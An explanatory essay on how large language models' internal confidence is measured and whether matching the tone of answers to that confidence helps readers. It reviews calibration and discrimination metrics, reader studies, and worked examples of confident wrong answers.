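# When AI answers sound as sure as the model is, and the model is wrong to be sure

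## Answer style, internal confidence and calibration

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one. Chatbots tend to answer factual questions in fluent, assured prose whether or not the answer is right. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) propose that an answer should sound firm only where the model would probably give the same answer again, and should carry a hedge elsewhere, such as "I think" or "I am not sure". The worry about this policy, which we call matched style, is that a model can be internally sure of a wrong answer. The error then appears in the firmest tone, which readers have learned to trust.

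### One answer in two styles

A 1.5 kg cart hits a stationary 0.5 kg cart and sticks to it. Which quantity do the two carts share straight afterwards: velocity, kinetic energy, mass or linear momentum? GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, correctly picked velocity. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, then had the model explain its pick in several styles. One explanation opens "I am sure that the answer is [A]" and another opens "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Both explain the same answer, and their tone differs only because the prompt told the model to mention that it was sure or that it was not.

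A reader who sees only one of these texts cannot know that. Participants in the study saw the explanation but none of the model's numbers, and had to estimate the probability that the answer was right. Most chatbot users are in the same position. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that they see the confidence a model puts into words and rarely the underlying statistics. They infer how sure the model is from the answer's expressed confidence, which includes its hedges, tone, detail and length.

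### Three readings of internal confidence

Internal confidence is a number between 0 and 1 that somebody computes from the model. There are three common ways to compute it.

The most direct way to measure a model's internal confidence is to read the probabilities of the answer's tokens. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues took the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token and rescaled them to sum to one. If the raw values were 0.48, 0.16, 0.12 and 0.04, they would sum to 0.80, so the internal confidence in A would be 0.48/0.80 = 0.60. Free-form answers run over several tokens, and multiplying the probabilities would penalise long answers. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean instead, so a two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.60.

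This reading can change even when the answer stays the same. Across five open models and four sets of questions, Kim and Kang held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Wording also affects the reading, because the model splits probability between different phrasings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

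A different approach asks the model whether its own answer is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had the model answer a question, then showed it the question and its proposed answer and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. The probability the model assigns to "True" is called P(True). *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) computes it as p(True) / (p(True) + p(False)), which discards any probability assigned to other words. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically near 0.5 when the prompt contained no worked examples. Adding examples helped, as did showing the model several of its other attempts at the question before asking about one of them.

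The remaining approach ignores the probabilities and asks the same question many times. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, drew 20 further answers to each question and had a second model check each one for contradiction with the original. Internal confidence is then

$$\text{conf}(A) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of sampled answers that contradict } A}{\text{number of sampled answers}}$$

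If the original answer puts Barack Obama's birth in 1961 and 5 of the 20 samples name another year, the internal confidence is 0.75. A sample that says "August 4, 1961" counts as agreeing with the original answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduces a related measure, semantic entropy, which groups the sampled answers by meaning and computes how widely the probability spreads over the groups, so a higher value means less certainty. The original version needs the model's probabilities. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes a variant that needs only the sampled texts, because it weights each group by its share of the samples.

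Sampling takes a lot of compute, and a small number of samples gives only a coarse measure of confidence. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) applied the method to automated marking with five samples per item. The samples agreed fully for 89.5% of the outputs, which therefore received a confidence of exactly 1.0. An answer style matched to these scores would sound equally sure for about nine in ten answers.

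Estimates of a model's internal confidence also disagree with each other. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) applied three estimators to the same written-out reasoning, based on token probabilities, resampling, and hidden states (the intermediate numbers inside the network). For the model QwQ-32B on a set of hard expert questions, the estimates averaged 0.61, 0.70 and 0.82 respectively. Part of the spread comes from scaling, since the token-based estimate has no natural upper limit and the team divides it by eight and clips it to fit between 0 and 1. Still, anyone who wants a model's answer style to follow its internal confidence has to specify which estimate they mean.

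### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is calibrated when it agrees with the record: among answers given at 0.7, 70% are correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by how many answers each bin holds:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\,\right|$$

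Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $N$ is the total, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share correct in the bin and $\text{conf}_b$ is its average confidence. An invented example with 100 answers:

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
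| 0.50 to 0.75 | 20 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| **Total** | **100** | | | | **0.100** |

Three quarters of the ECE of 0.10 comes from the top bin, where the model's confidence implies that one answer in twenty is wrong, but one in five actually is. A model whose style matched its confidence would state those answers most firmly. ECE ignores direction, so a given value can come from overconfidence, underconfidence or a mixture.

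A model can get a better ECE than another just because it is more accurate. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a model gives the same confidence q to every answer and has accuracy a, its ECE is |a − q|. If two models both report 1.0 on every answer, the more accurate one gets the better ECE, although neither ever warns the reader that an answer might be wrong. Across 40 comparisons between pairs of real models, the larger one model's lead in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other's (a correlation of −0.67).

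Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three correct answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.4. The correct answer has the higher confidence in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

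A model can do well on one of these measures and very badly on the other. Yona and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, give the example of a model that reports 0.6 on every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its calibration is perfect (|0.6 − 0.6| = 0), but its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie. A reader can learn its average error rate from these scores, but not which answers to doubt. The reverse case is a model that gives 0.99 to each correct answer and 0.95 to each wrong one, and is right half the time. Its AUROC is 1, but its ECE is 0.47, and if its wording followed the raw numbers, all its answers would sound nearly certain. This second model is much easier to repair, because someone who knew its record could catch every error with a threshold of 0.97, while no threshold can separate the first model's right answers from its wrong ones.

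Real systems fall in between. The same paper reviews published results on factual questions and reports that most AUROC values are between 0.70 and 0.85. It then simulates well-calibrated confidence with an AUROC of 0.71 and a quarter of the answers wrong. Withholding enough of the less confident answers to reduce the error rate to 5% would also withhold 52% of the correct ones. AUROC also depends on which confidence reading is used. In Kim and Kang's experiment, the token score for identical answers had an average AUROC of 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt.

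### Faithfulness

Calibration and discrimination both compare confidence with the truth. Faithfulness compares what the model says with its own internal confidence, and the truth does not enter into it. The 2024 paper by Yona and colleagues splits a response into its separate claims and scores

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\,\text{expressed}_i - \text{internal}_i\,\right|$$

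where $n$ is the number of claims. Their example is a response about Barack Obama that flatly calls him an American politician, then gives 1961 as his birth year but hedges it with "I think" and "I'm not sure". Say the first claim has an expressed confidence of 1.0 and an internal confidence of 1.0, and the second has 0.5 and 0.9. Faithfulness is 1 − (0 + 0.4)/2 = 0.8. The response loses marks for a hedge it did not need, just as it would for a missing one.

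Internal confidence comes from one of the readings above, while expressed confidence is the probability a reader would give to the claim based on its wording alone. Human raters can estimate this directly, but for large experiments researchers use a judge model, prompted with examples that pair hedged phrases with scores. To check their judge, the 2024 team rewrote 100 answers with different hedges and compared its scores with survey data on the probabilities people attach to such phrases. The two broadly agreed. Gani and colleagues compared a newer judge with human ratings of short texts and found a correlation of 0.88. This is good agreement with the average rater, but it doesn't measure how far individual readers differ from that average.

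A plain average of faithfulness gives a high score to a model that is nearly always sure and always sounds sure. The 2024 paper therefore also reports an average that weights all levels of internal confidence equally. A model that answers everything firmly scores 0.5 on this measure. Five GPT and Gemini models, answering in their default style, scored between 0.52 and 0.57. The 2026 paper reports scores of 0.5 to 0.7 for state-of-the-art models, so the policy could still change how answers sound by a lot.

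Suppose a model answers without hedging that Obama was born in 1962, and its internal confidence in that answer is 0.95. Its faithfulness is about 0.95, but the answer is wrong. *MetaFaith* (2025), which offers a prompting method for raising faithfulness, cautions system designers not to assume that better wording has solved over-reliance.

### From correctness to action

Whether a reader ends up better off depends on a chain:

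correctness → internal confidence → expressed confidence → reader's belief → reader's action

A model's internal confidence can fail to track whether its answers are correct. The dangerous case is the confident error, a wrong answer in which the model has high internal confidence. ECE and AUROC measure how well internal confidence tracks correctness, and matching an answer's style to that confidence does not improve the tracking.

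Matched style concerns the next link, from internal to expressed confidence. This link fails when a model gives an assured answer even though its samples contradict one another and, less obviously, when its hedges have no stable meaning. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) measured the average internal confidence behind each hedge in 13 models and tested how well that average held up on other questions. For GPT-5, the average was off by 0.11 on questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on other datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, at 0.08 and 0.12, but partly because its hedges all stood for much the same level of confidence, so a reader would learn little from which one it used.

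The reader then has to interpret the text, and may infer confidence from features that weren't meant to express it. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), people interpret a statement without hedges as confident. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations also raised readers' belief in an answer, without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With GPT-3.5's default explanations, readers' estimates had an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.75 for the model's token probabilities, so readers missed much of the information in those probabilities.

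What people believe about an answer doesn't fully determine how they act on it. Experiments cited in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that people adjust how much they rely on a model according to how confident it appears. However, when Steyvers and colleagues selected explanations whose tone matched the model's internal confidence, readers got better at judging whether the answers were correct but no better at answering the questions themselves, which most of them lacked the expertise to do. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants who overrode the model were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

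## The case for matching style to confidence

The best experimental evidence for matched style comes from the study with the colliding carts, which Steyvers and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They measured how well a model's answers convey its internal confidence to readers, then tested whether different wording would convey it better.

### What readers miss in default answers

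In the main experiments, 301 people living in the United States each judged 40 answers. Some judged answers by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The others judged short trivia answers from a model the paper calls GPT-4o, although its methods section names the smaller gpt-4o-mini. The team measured internal confidence using the probabilities of the answer letters for the multiple-choice questions and P(True) for the trivia.

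Steyvers and colleagues chose their questions so that different levels of internal confidence would come up about equally often, which made the models look less accurate than usual. GPT-4o got 63% of the chosen trivia questions right, compared with 85% of a larger sample of 5,000. On ordinary trivia questions, answers worded to match GPT-4o's confidence would therefore sound sure more often than they did in the experiment.

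A group of 122 participants read explanations in the models' default style. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 and 0.78 for GPT-4o. The readers' confidence scored only 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing. The team calls this difference the discrimination gap. The calibration gap is the difference in expected calibration error (ECE) between model and readers. For GPT-3.5, the ECE was 0.10 for the model's own confidence and 0.26 for its readers'. On the multiple-choice questions, most of the readers' error was overconfidence. In a UC Irvine (2025) statement about the study, Steyvers describes "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know".

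People who thought they knew the subject did no better. With GPT-3.5, participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% had an AUROC of 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the rest, a difference too small to count as evidence of an effect.

### Choosing the wording by confidence

The other 179 participants read explanations in nine styles, which combined three stated levels of confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") with three formats (a long explanation, a short one, or a bare statement with no reasons). For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the bare statements were about nine words long.

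Tone strongly affected how much readers believed an answer. With all three models, they believed "somewhat sure" answers more than "not sure" ones, and "sure" answers more than "somewhat sure" ones. The Bayes factor for each step was over 100, meaning the data were more than 100 times as probable if tone had an effect as if it didn't.

People believed long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than bare statements. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 favours no real difference. Both figures are near chance because the team assigned the tone without regard to the model's confidence, so whether an answer opened with "I am sure" had no connection with whether it was right.

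To find out what would happen if tone did follow confidence, Steyvers and colleagues applied a rule with two thresholds to the internal confidence $p$:

$$\text{wording} = \begin{cases} \text{"not sure"} & \text{if } p \le \theta_1 \\ \text{"somewhat sure"} & \text{if } \theta_1 < p \le \theta_2 \\ \text{"sure"} & \text{if } p > \theta_2 \end{cases}$$

For GPT-3.5 the thresholds were 0.65 and 0.75, so an answer with an internal confidence of 0.60 should open with "I am not sure" and one at 0.80 with "I am sure". No participant used a system that worked this way. The team instead reanalyzed its existing ratings, keeping only those where the participant happened to have seen the wording the rule would choose.

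| Measure and model | Internal confidence | Readers, default style | Readers, matched style |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| AUROC, PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| AUROC, GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |
| ECE, GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| ECE, PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| ECE, GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |

Matching style to confidence leaves the content of every answer unchanged, but it closed about two thirds of the discrimination gap for GPT-3.5, half for GPT-4o and a third for PaLM 2. Calibration also improved for all three.

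Two thirds of the styles in this experiment were short or very short, and short texts lower belief, so length rather than matching might have reduced overconfidence. A further experiment with 81 people makes this less likely. In it, the models rewrote their own default explanations to sound unsure, somewhat sure or very sure, and the team did not vary the length. After the same filtering, readers had an AUROC of 0.678 for GPT-3.5 and 0.689 for PaLM 2, with an ECE of 0.158 and 0.195 respectively. These results are close to the main ones for GPT-3.5 and better for PaLM 2.

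Research also supports setting the wording from a computed number, as this rule does, rather than just asking the model how sure it is. Steyvers and Peters (2025) review work on both approaches in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* and report that confidence computed from token probabilities consistently tracks accuracy more closely than the confidence a model states when asked.

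### What the experiments leave open

Because the matching was simulated, participants saw "I am sure" attached to both good and bad answers and had no chance to get used to a matched system. The experiment therefore measured how people respond when they take the words at face value. Someone who used a matched system every day might learn that its confident answers are usually right, and rely on them more than these participants did. That could increase both the benefits of matching and the harm from a confident wrong answer.

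The team chose the thresholds that gave the best combination of AUROC and ECE on the same ratings it then reported, and computing those scores requires knowing which answers were right. The effect doesn't depend entirely on this tuning. Averaged over all the thresholds tried for GPT-3.5, readers' AUROC was 0.649 and their ECE 0.203, still better than with default explanations. But GPT-4o was somewhat underconfident on the trivia questions, and its tuned rule made every answer above 0.60 sound "sure", while a rule that simply translated 0.61 into words would have sounded much more doubtful. Readers ended up better calibrated than the model's own confidence (0.111 against 0.141), probably because the thresholds corrected for some of that underconfidence.

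As the previous section noted, people got better at judging the model's answers, but their own answers did not improve. In the multiple-choice experiments, they went along with the model 82% of the time. A well-placed hedge gave readers without expertise a reason to look something up, but they had no way to do that in the experiment.

The models behind the reader figures above are also old, from GPT-3.5's generation. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) provides more recent evidence on wording, covering 30 models and 10 tasks. On individual answers, the confidence in a model's words agrees only weakly with its internal confidence. Agreement tends to be better on easier tasks, and prompts that suggest a confident attitude make the wording more confident without improving the match. The gap therefore remains in newer models, but the older reader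 figures may not show how much readers would gain from closing it.

Steyvers and colleagues give no separate figure for whether people believe wrong answers more under matching than in the default style when the model's internal confidence is high. This is the most important omission, because these are the answers that worry critics of matched style. The closest measure they report is overconfidence error, which counts only the cases where readers' confidence exceeds the answers' accuracy and gives more weight to higher levels of confidence. It fell from 0.220 to 0.107 for GPT-3.5, from 0.229 to 0.168 for PaLM 2 and from 0.084 to 0.008 for GPT-4o. But this measure groups answers by the reader's confidence rather than the model's, so it doesn't isolate the wrong answers that the model was sure of.

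An invented example shows why the published measures can't settle whether to match style to confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 50 with high internal confidence and 50 with low. It gets 40 of the high-confidence answers right and 20 of the low-confidence ones. In the default style, readers give every answer a 0.75 chance of being right. When the style matches the model's confidence, they give the high-confidence answers a 0.85 chance and the low-confidence ones 0.45.

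- ECE falls from 0.15 to 0.05.
- AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.71.
- Average belief in the 40 wrong answers falls from 0.75 to 0.55.
- Belief in the 10 confident errors rises from 0.75 to 0.85.

Every summary measure could improve while the ten most dangerous answers become more convincing. The published results neither rule this out nor show that it happened. The team has made its behavioural data public, so it should be possible to check by comparing ratings of the same high-confidence wrong answers under the "sure" wording and the default one.

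*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports something close to the missing number. People judged an AI partner's turns with and without hedges. When the researchers, who knew which turns were wrong, hedged exactly those, acceptance of them fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of correct turns did not change significantly (79% to 74%). When the researchers placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, some errors went unhedged, and people accepted those 62% of the time, up from 56%. That rise is small, and so was the experiment, with only 36 wrong turns for the perfectly placed hedges to mark. The result is only a hint that people may believe unhedged errors more when other turns carry hedges.

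### Faithful uncertainty

In their 2026 paper, Yona and colleagues reach much the same policy by arguing from what a model can know about itself, and they call the goal faithful uncertainty. They would count a model's false statement as a hallucination only if it lacks an appropriate hedge, whereas researchers often count any false statement. If a model says "I think it was 1962, but I'm not sure" and the year is wrong, they treat the answer as a hypothesis that the reader can check.

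They argue that matching wording to confidence is feasible even though nobody knows how to make a model recognise all its errors. One of the obscure questions they quote is which US television station first showed the Canadian series *To Serve and Protect*. To eliminate false answers, a developer needs the model to tell whether the station it names is correct, and the model may not contain the information required for that. Making the answer faithful only requires knowing whether the model would name the same station again, which repeated sampling can estimate, so the developer can score the wording without looking up the station.

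This argument seems right, though Yona and colleagues acknowledge practical obstacles. A developer can compute a model's internal confidence, and the model could in principle learn to put it into words. But the model might learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name, and appear faithful without drawing on its internal state. Training examples also become outdated. If a developer teaches a model to say "I don't know" about a fact and the model turns out to know it, the hedge is false, and the reverse can also happen. A single confidence number also can't distinguish doubt about what the question means from doubt about the answer, and readers need different wording for each.

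The promised gain for the reader is that the model can give uncertain answers without presenting them as facts. Suppose it has 100 answers, each with an internal confidence of 0.6, and 60 are right. If the model refuses to answer, the reader loses the 60 correct answers, and the same paper argues that this loss is hard to avoid for a model that may only answer or abstain. If it states all 100 flatly, the reader gets 40 errors with no warning. If it hedges, the reader gets all 100 and knows to check them. Yona and colleagues compare this to trusting a doctor, whom patients don't expect to know everything but value for distinguishing a firm diagnosis from a guess.

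They also consider the complaint that users like decisive answers and find constant hedging tiresome. They reply that the proposal applies to factual claims, not creative work, and that a hedge in a long answer can attach to a single date or line of code. This addresses excessive hedging, but not the user who prefers a confident answer even when the confidence is unwarranted.

Yona and colleagues concede that better wording can't fix errors the model makes with confidence. If 19 of 20 samples name the same wrong station, a firm answer is faithful, and the hedge the reader needed would count as a fault. They call these cases "honest mistakes" and still classify them as hallucinations under their narrower definition. Their remedy is to give models more knowledge, and they think that work should continue alongside work on faithful wording.

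How many honest mistakes there would be depends on the model and on how much confidence it takes to sound firm. The paper's simulation, in which a quarter of all answers are wrong, allows a rough estimate. It draws a raw score $s$ between 0 and 1 for each answer, from a Beta(1.8, 1.0) distribution for right answers and a Beta(1.0, 1.3) distribution for wrong ones. Right answers tend to score higher, but the two distributions overlap a lot. It then recalibrates the scores almost perfectly. The calibrated confidence at a given raw score is the share of answers there that are right:

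$$c(s) = \frac{0.75 \times 1.8\,s^{0.8}}{0.75 \times 1.8\,s^{0.8} + 0.25 \times 1.3\,(1-s)^{0.3}}$$

This reaches 0.8 when $s$ is about 0.65. Under the second distribution, the share of wrong answers above a score $s$ is $(1-s)^{1.3}$, or about 26% at that score. If the model sounded firm from 0.8 upwards, roughly a quarter of its errors would sound firm, and about one firm answer in seven would be wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.9 cuts the share of errors that sound firm to about 3%, but only 11% of the correct answers would still sound firm. The paper doesn't report these figures, though they follow from its settings. They assume nearly perfect calibration, and an overconfident model would do worse.

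### What both works assume about internal confidence

Steyvers and colleagues were able to improve readers' judgement because the models' internal confidence was already informative, with an AUROC of at least 0.746 on the questions in the experiment. If the AUROC had been 0.55, even wording that matched the models' confidence perfectly would have done little to help readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

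Yona and colleagues need that assumption for the benefits they promise, though not to define faithfulness or to train for it. They write that a faithful hedge is information users can act on whether or not the model is right. This is true in one sense, since the hedge shows whether the model would repeat its answer. But a reader who asks about a television station wants to know about the station, so the model's consistency is useful only to the extent that consistent answers tend to be correct. The paper states this condition in its example with 100 answers, where 60 would be right only if the confidence is calibrated. If only 30 were right, the same hedge would still report the model's state faithfully, but it would mislead the reader about the odds of a correct answer.

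The argument that matched style is feasible depends on access to the model, while the argument that it helps readers depends on the model's confidence tracking how likely it is to be right. That confidence can be misplaced even when the wording reflects it faithfully.

The evidence on that second premise is mixed. Steyvers and Peters report an AUROC of 0.778 for GPT-3.5 on MMLU, with clear overconfidence and an ECE of 0.115. A version of GPT-4.1 mini trained to state its confidence on trivia questions had an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.07, so methods for improving confidence estimates can help. They also cite work on medical reasoning that found models poor at recognising gaps in their own knowledge, and they attribute part of the disagreement between studies to different ways of measuring confidence. They caution that AUROC can rise simply because a model has become better at the task.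 A higher score for a newer model is therefore weak evidence that it has become better at recognising its mistakes.

Both works also depend on the relation between confidence and correctness staying the same across the questions people ask. Steyvers and colleagues tuned their thresholds separately for each model and question set. The confidence at which an answer should sound "sure" was 0.75 for GPT-3.5 on exam questions and 0.60 for GPT-4o on trivia. A chatbot gets exam questions, trivia and many other kinds of questions mixed together, so a threshold that suits one kind may be badly wrong for another.

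## How matched style can deepen trust in wrong answers

Matched style passes a model's internal confidence on to the reader, even where the model is confident and wrong. The objection to it runs as follows:

1. Readers treat the style of an answer as evidence of whether it is right.
2. They give style more weight as it becomes more informative.
3. Internal confidence is sometimes high on wrong answers.
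4. Readers cannot tell which answers these are.
5. So readers come to trust those wrong answers more.

### How well the premises hold

Readers use style as evidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's".

People may give style more weight as it becomes more informative, but this is less certain. The clearest support comes from Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*. They showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's guess at the most common colour and its confidence as a percentage. Participants said whether they thought the guess was right and immediately found out. The colours were equally common, so the percentage was the only clue. When the AI's confidence matched its accuracy, participants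 accepted 72% of its correct guesses in the first ten of 50 rounds and 90% in the last ten. Their acceptance of wrong guesses fell from 48% to 18%.

These people learned to rely on a signal that was much better than the one a language model provides. Someone who used the experiment's signal perfectly would have judged 97% of the guesses correctly. The AI therefore made almost no confident errors, so the experiment can't show how people respond to such errors.

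Other evidence suggests that trust may have little room to grow. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a language model that argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. People tended to rely on the model heavily from the start. Their reliance fell when feedback showed them its errors, but it did not rise when the model had a good record. The study varied the model's accuracy rather than its tone, but if people already believe most of what a model tells them, an informative style can't raise their belief by much.

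Models do make confident errors. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* tested models on puzzles in which they had to pick the piece a person described. With each step from boards of distinct pieces to boards with look-alikes, accuracy dropped by 12 to 25 percentage points, while the models' measured uncertainty hardly changed. The models tended to put their highest probability on a single look-alike instead of spreading it over several, so they chose the wrong piece almost as confidently as the right one.

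Some readers can spot a confident error because they know the subject or look the answer up, but most seem unable to spot one from the text alone. Jones and colleagues found that their model was better at arguing for truths than for falsehoods only when people were already very confident in their own answer. Experts can miss errors too. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw a model's uncertainty scores alongside its classifications of blood cells, but still agreed with the model in 12 of the 30 responses where it was wrong. The sample is small, so this figure is rough.

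Looking things up would catch more errors, but a display of confidence can discourage people from doing it. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people hard medical questions and a language model's answers. Participants who saw an uncertainty score for each step of the model's reasoning used web searches and source links less.

The premises are therefore plausible for many readers, though the second is the most doubtful. Even if all hold, the conclusion is incomplete because it leaves out which other style would have led readers to trust those answers less.

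### What matching leaves uncorrected

Take a reader who believes an answer exactly as much as its wording suggests. How far the wording misleads this reader is the difference between expressed confidence and accuracy, which splits into two parts:

$$\text{expressed} - \text{accuracy} = (\text{expressed} - \text{internal}) + (\text{internal} - \text{accuracy})$$

Accuracy here means the share of correct answers among those with the same internal confidence. Matched style eliminates the gap between expressed and internal confidence but doesn't change the gap between internal confidence and accuracy.

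Suppose a model has an internal confidence of 0.9 in a group of answers and gets 70% of them right. It could word them in three ways:

| Wording | Expressed confidence | Expressed − internal | Internal − accuracy | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete certainty | 1.0 | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Matched style | 0.9 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| More cautious | 0.7 | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |

The matched answer is perfectly faithful but overstates the odds by 0.2. The cautious wording has the lowest faithfulness of the three, at 0.8, but it alone gives the reader the right odds, because it understates the model's confidence by as much as the model is overconfident. Matching makes wording more accurate only when the model's internal confidence is closer to its accuracy than the confidence expressed in the other style. In this example, matching is more accurate than complete certainty and less accurate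 than the cautious wording.

Reducing one part of the error does not reliably reduce the other. *MetaFaith* compared faithfulness with ECE across datasets for 16 models and found mostly weak correlations, ranging from −0.31 to 0.58. A positive correlation means the model was more faithful on datasets where its internal confidence was less accurate. The paper also tested a prompting method meant to improve calibration by having the model state facts and reflect on them before answering. On questions about obscure entities, this method cut GPT-4o-mini's faithfulness from 0.57 to 0.21.

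How much of a reader's error counts as bad wording also depends on how one measures the model's internal confidence. Suppose token probabilities put confidence in an answer at 0.61 and hidden states put it at 0.82, like the averages Gani and colleagues found for one model, and the answer's wording conveyed 0.82. The wording would be perfectly faithful by the hidden-state measure and 0.21 too confident by the token measure. If such answers were right 60% of the time, a reader who trusted the wording would overestimate the chance that an answer was right by 0.22 by either measure. Gani and colleagues suggest that models may have no single uncertainty signal that every estimator would recover.

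### One hundred answers

Poor calibration is not the only source of trouble. Matched style can raise belief in particular wrong answers even when a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated. Imagine 100 answers to familiar questions, the kind on which readers have already seen the model's record:

| Style of answer | Right | Wrong | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds confident | 54 | 6 | 60 | 0.90 |
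| Hedged | 16 | 24 | 40 | 0.40 |
| All answers | 70 | 30 | 100 | 0.70 |

The model's internal confidence is 0.90 for the first group and 0.40 for the second, so both brackets in the equation above are zero. Its AUROC is 0.79, within the range that Yona and colleagues report for factual questions.

If all 100 answers came in one style, a reader who knew the model's record could only believe each of them at 0.70. Under matched style, the same reader can use the wording as evidence. Bayes' rule in odds form multiplies the odds before seeing the wording by how much more often that wording accompanies right answers than wrong ones:

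$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{confident})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{confident})} = \frac{70}{30} \times \frac{54/70}{6/30} = \frac{7}{3} \times \frac{27}{7} = 9$$

Confident wording accompanies 77% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so it is strong evidence that an answer is right. It raises the odds of a right answer from 7 to 3 to 9 to 1, a probability of 0.90. A hedge lowers them to 7/3 × 2/7 = 2/3, a probability of 0.40.

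The reader's belief in the six confident errors has risen from 0.70 to 0.90. The reader reasoned correctly, and 0.90 is exactly right for the confident answers as a group. The six errors gain credibility because they sound like the 54 correct confident answers.

Across all 30 wrong answers, however, average belief has fallen:

$$\frac{6 \times 0.90 + 24 \times 0.40}{30} = 0.50$$

This fall is not an accident of the numbers. Among answers a calibrated reader believes at $q$, a share $1-q$ is wrong. If $a$ is the overall accuracy, it follows that

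$$\text{average belief in wrong answers} = a - \frac{\text{Var}(q)}{1-a}$$

where $\text{Var}(q)$ is the variance of belief over all the answers. In the example it is 0.06, so the average is 0.70 − 0.06/0.30 = 0.50. A variance is never negative, so matched style can't raise this reader's average belief in wrong answers above what it would be under a single style.

Hart and Rinott (2020) show in *Posterior Probabilities* that, in general, an outsider who already knows the truth should expect new evidence to raise the probability that someone updating by Bayes' rule gives to the truth. For our wrong answers, the reader's average belief that the answer is wrong rises from 0.30 to 0.50. Hart and Rinott remark that even this simple consequence still seems to be widely unknown.

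The objection is therefore false, for this reader, as a claim about wrong answers in general, but true of the confident errors. The two effects also grow together. Suppose the model still gives 60 confident answers and still gets 70 of the 100 right, but its confidence becomes more or less informative:

| Right among the 60 confident answers | Confident errors | Belief in each |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 18 | 0.70 |
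| 54 | 6 | 0.90 |
| 57 | 3 | 0.95 |

As the signal improves, confident errors become rarer and each one becomes more convincing.

Whether that is a good trade depends on what the reader does next. Suppose checking an answer takes 1 unit of effort and always catches any error, while an error that gets through does harm equal to 5 units. If the reader believes each answer has a 0.70 chance of being right, the expected loss from leaving one unchecked is 0.30 × 5 = 1.5, so the reader checks all 100, for a total loss of 100. Under matched style, the expected loss from leaving a confident answer unchecked is only 0.5, so the reader checks just the 40 hedged answers and misses six errors, for a total loss of 40 + 30 = 70.

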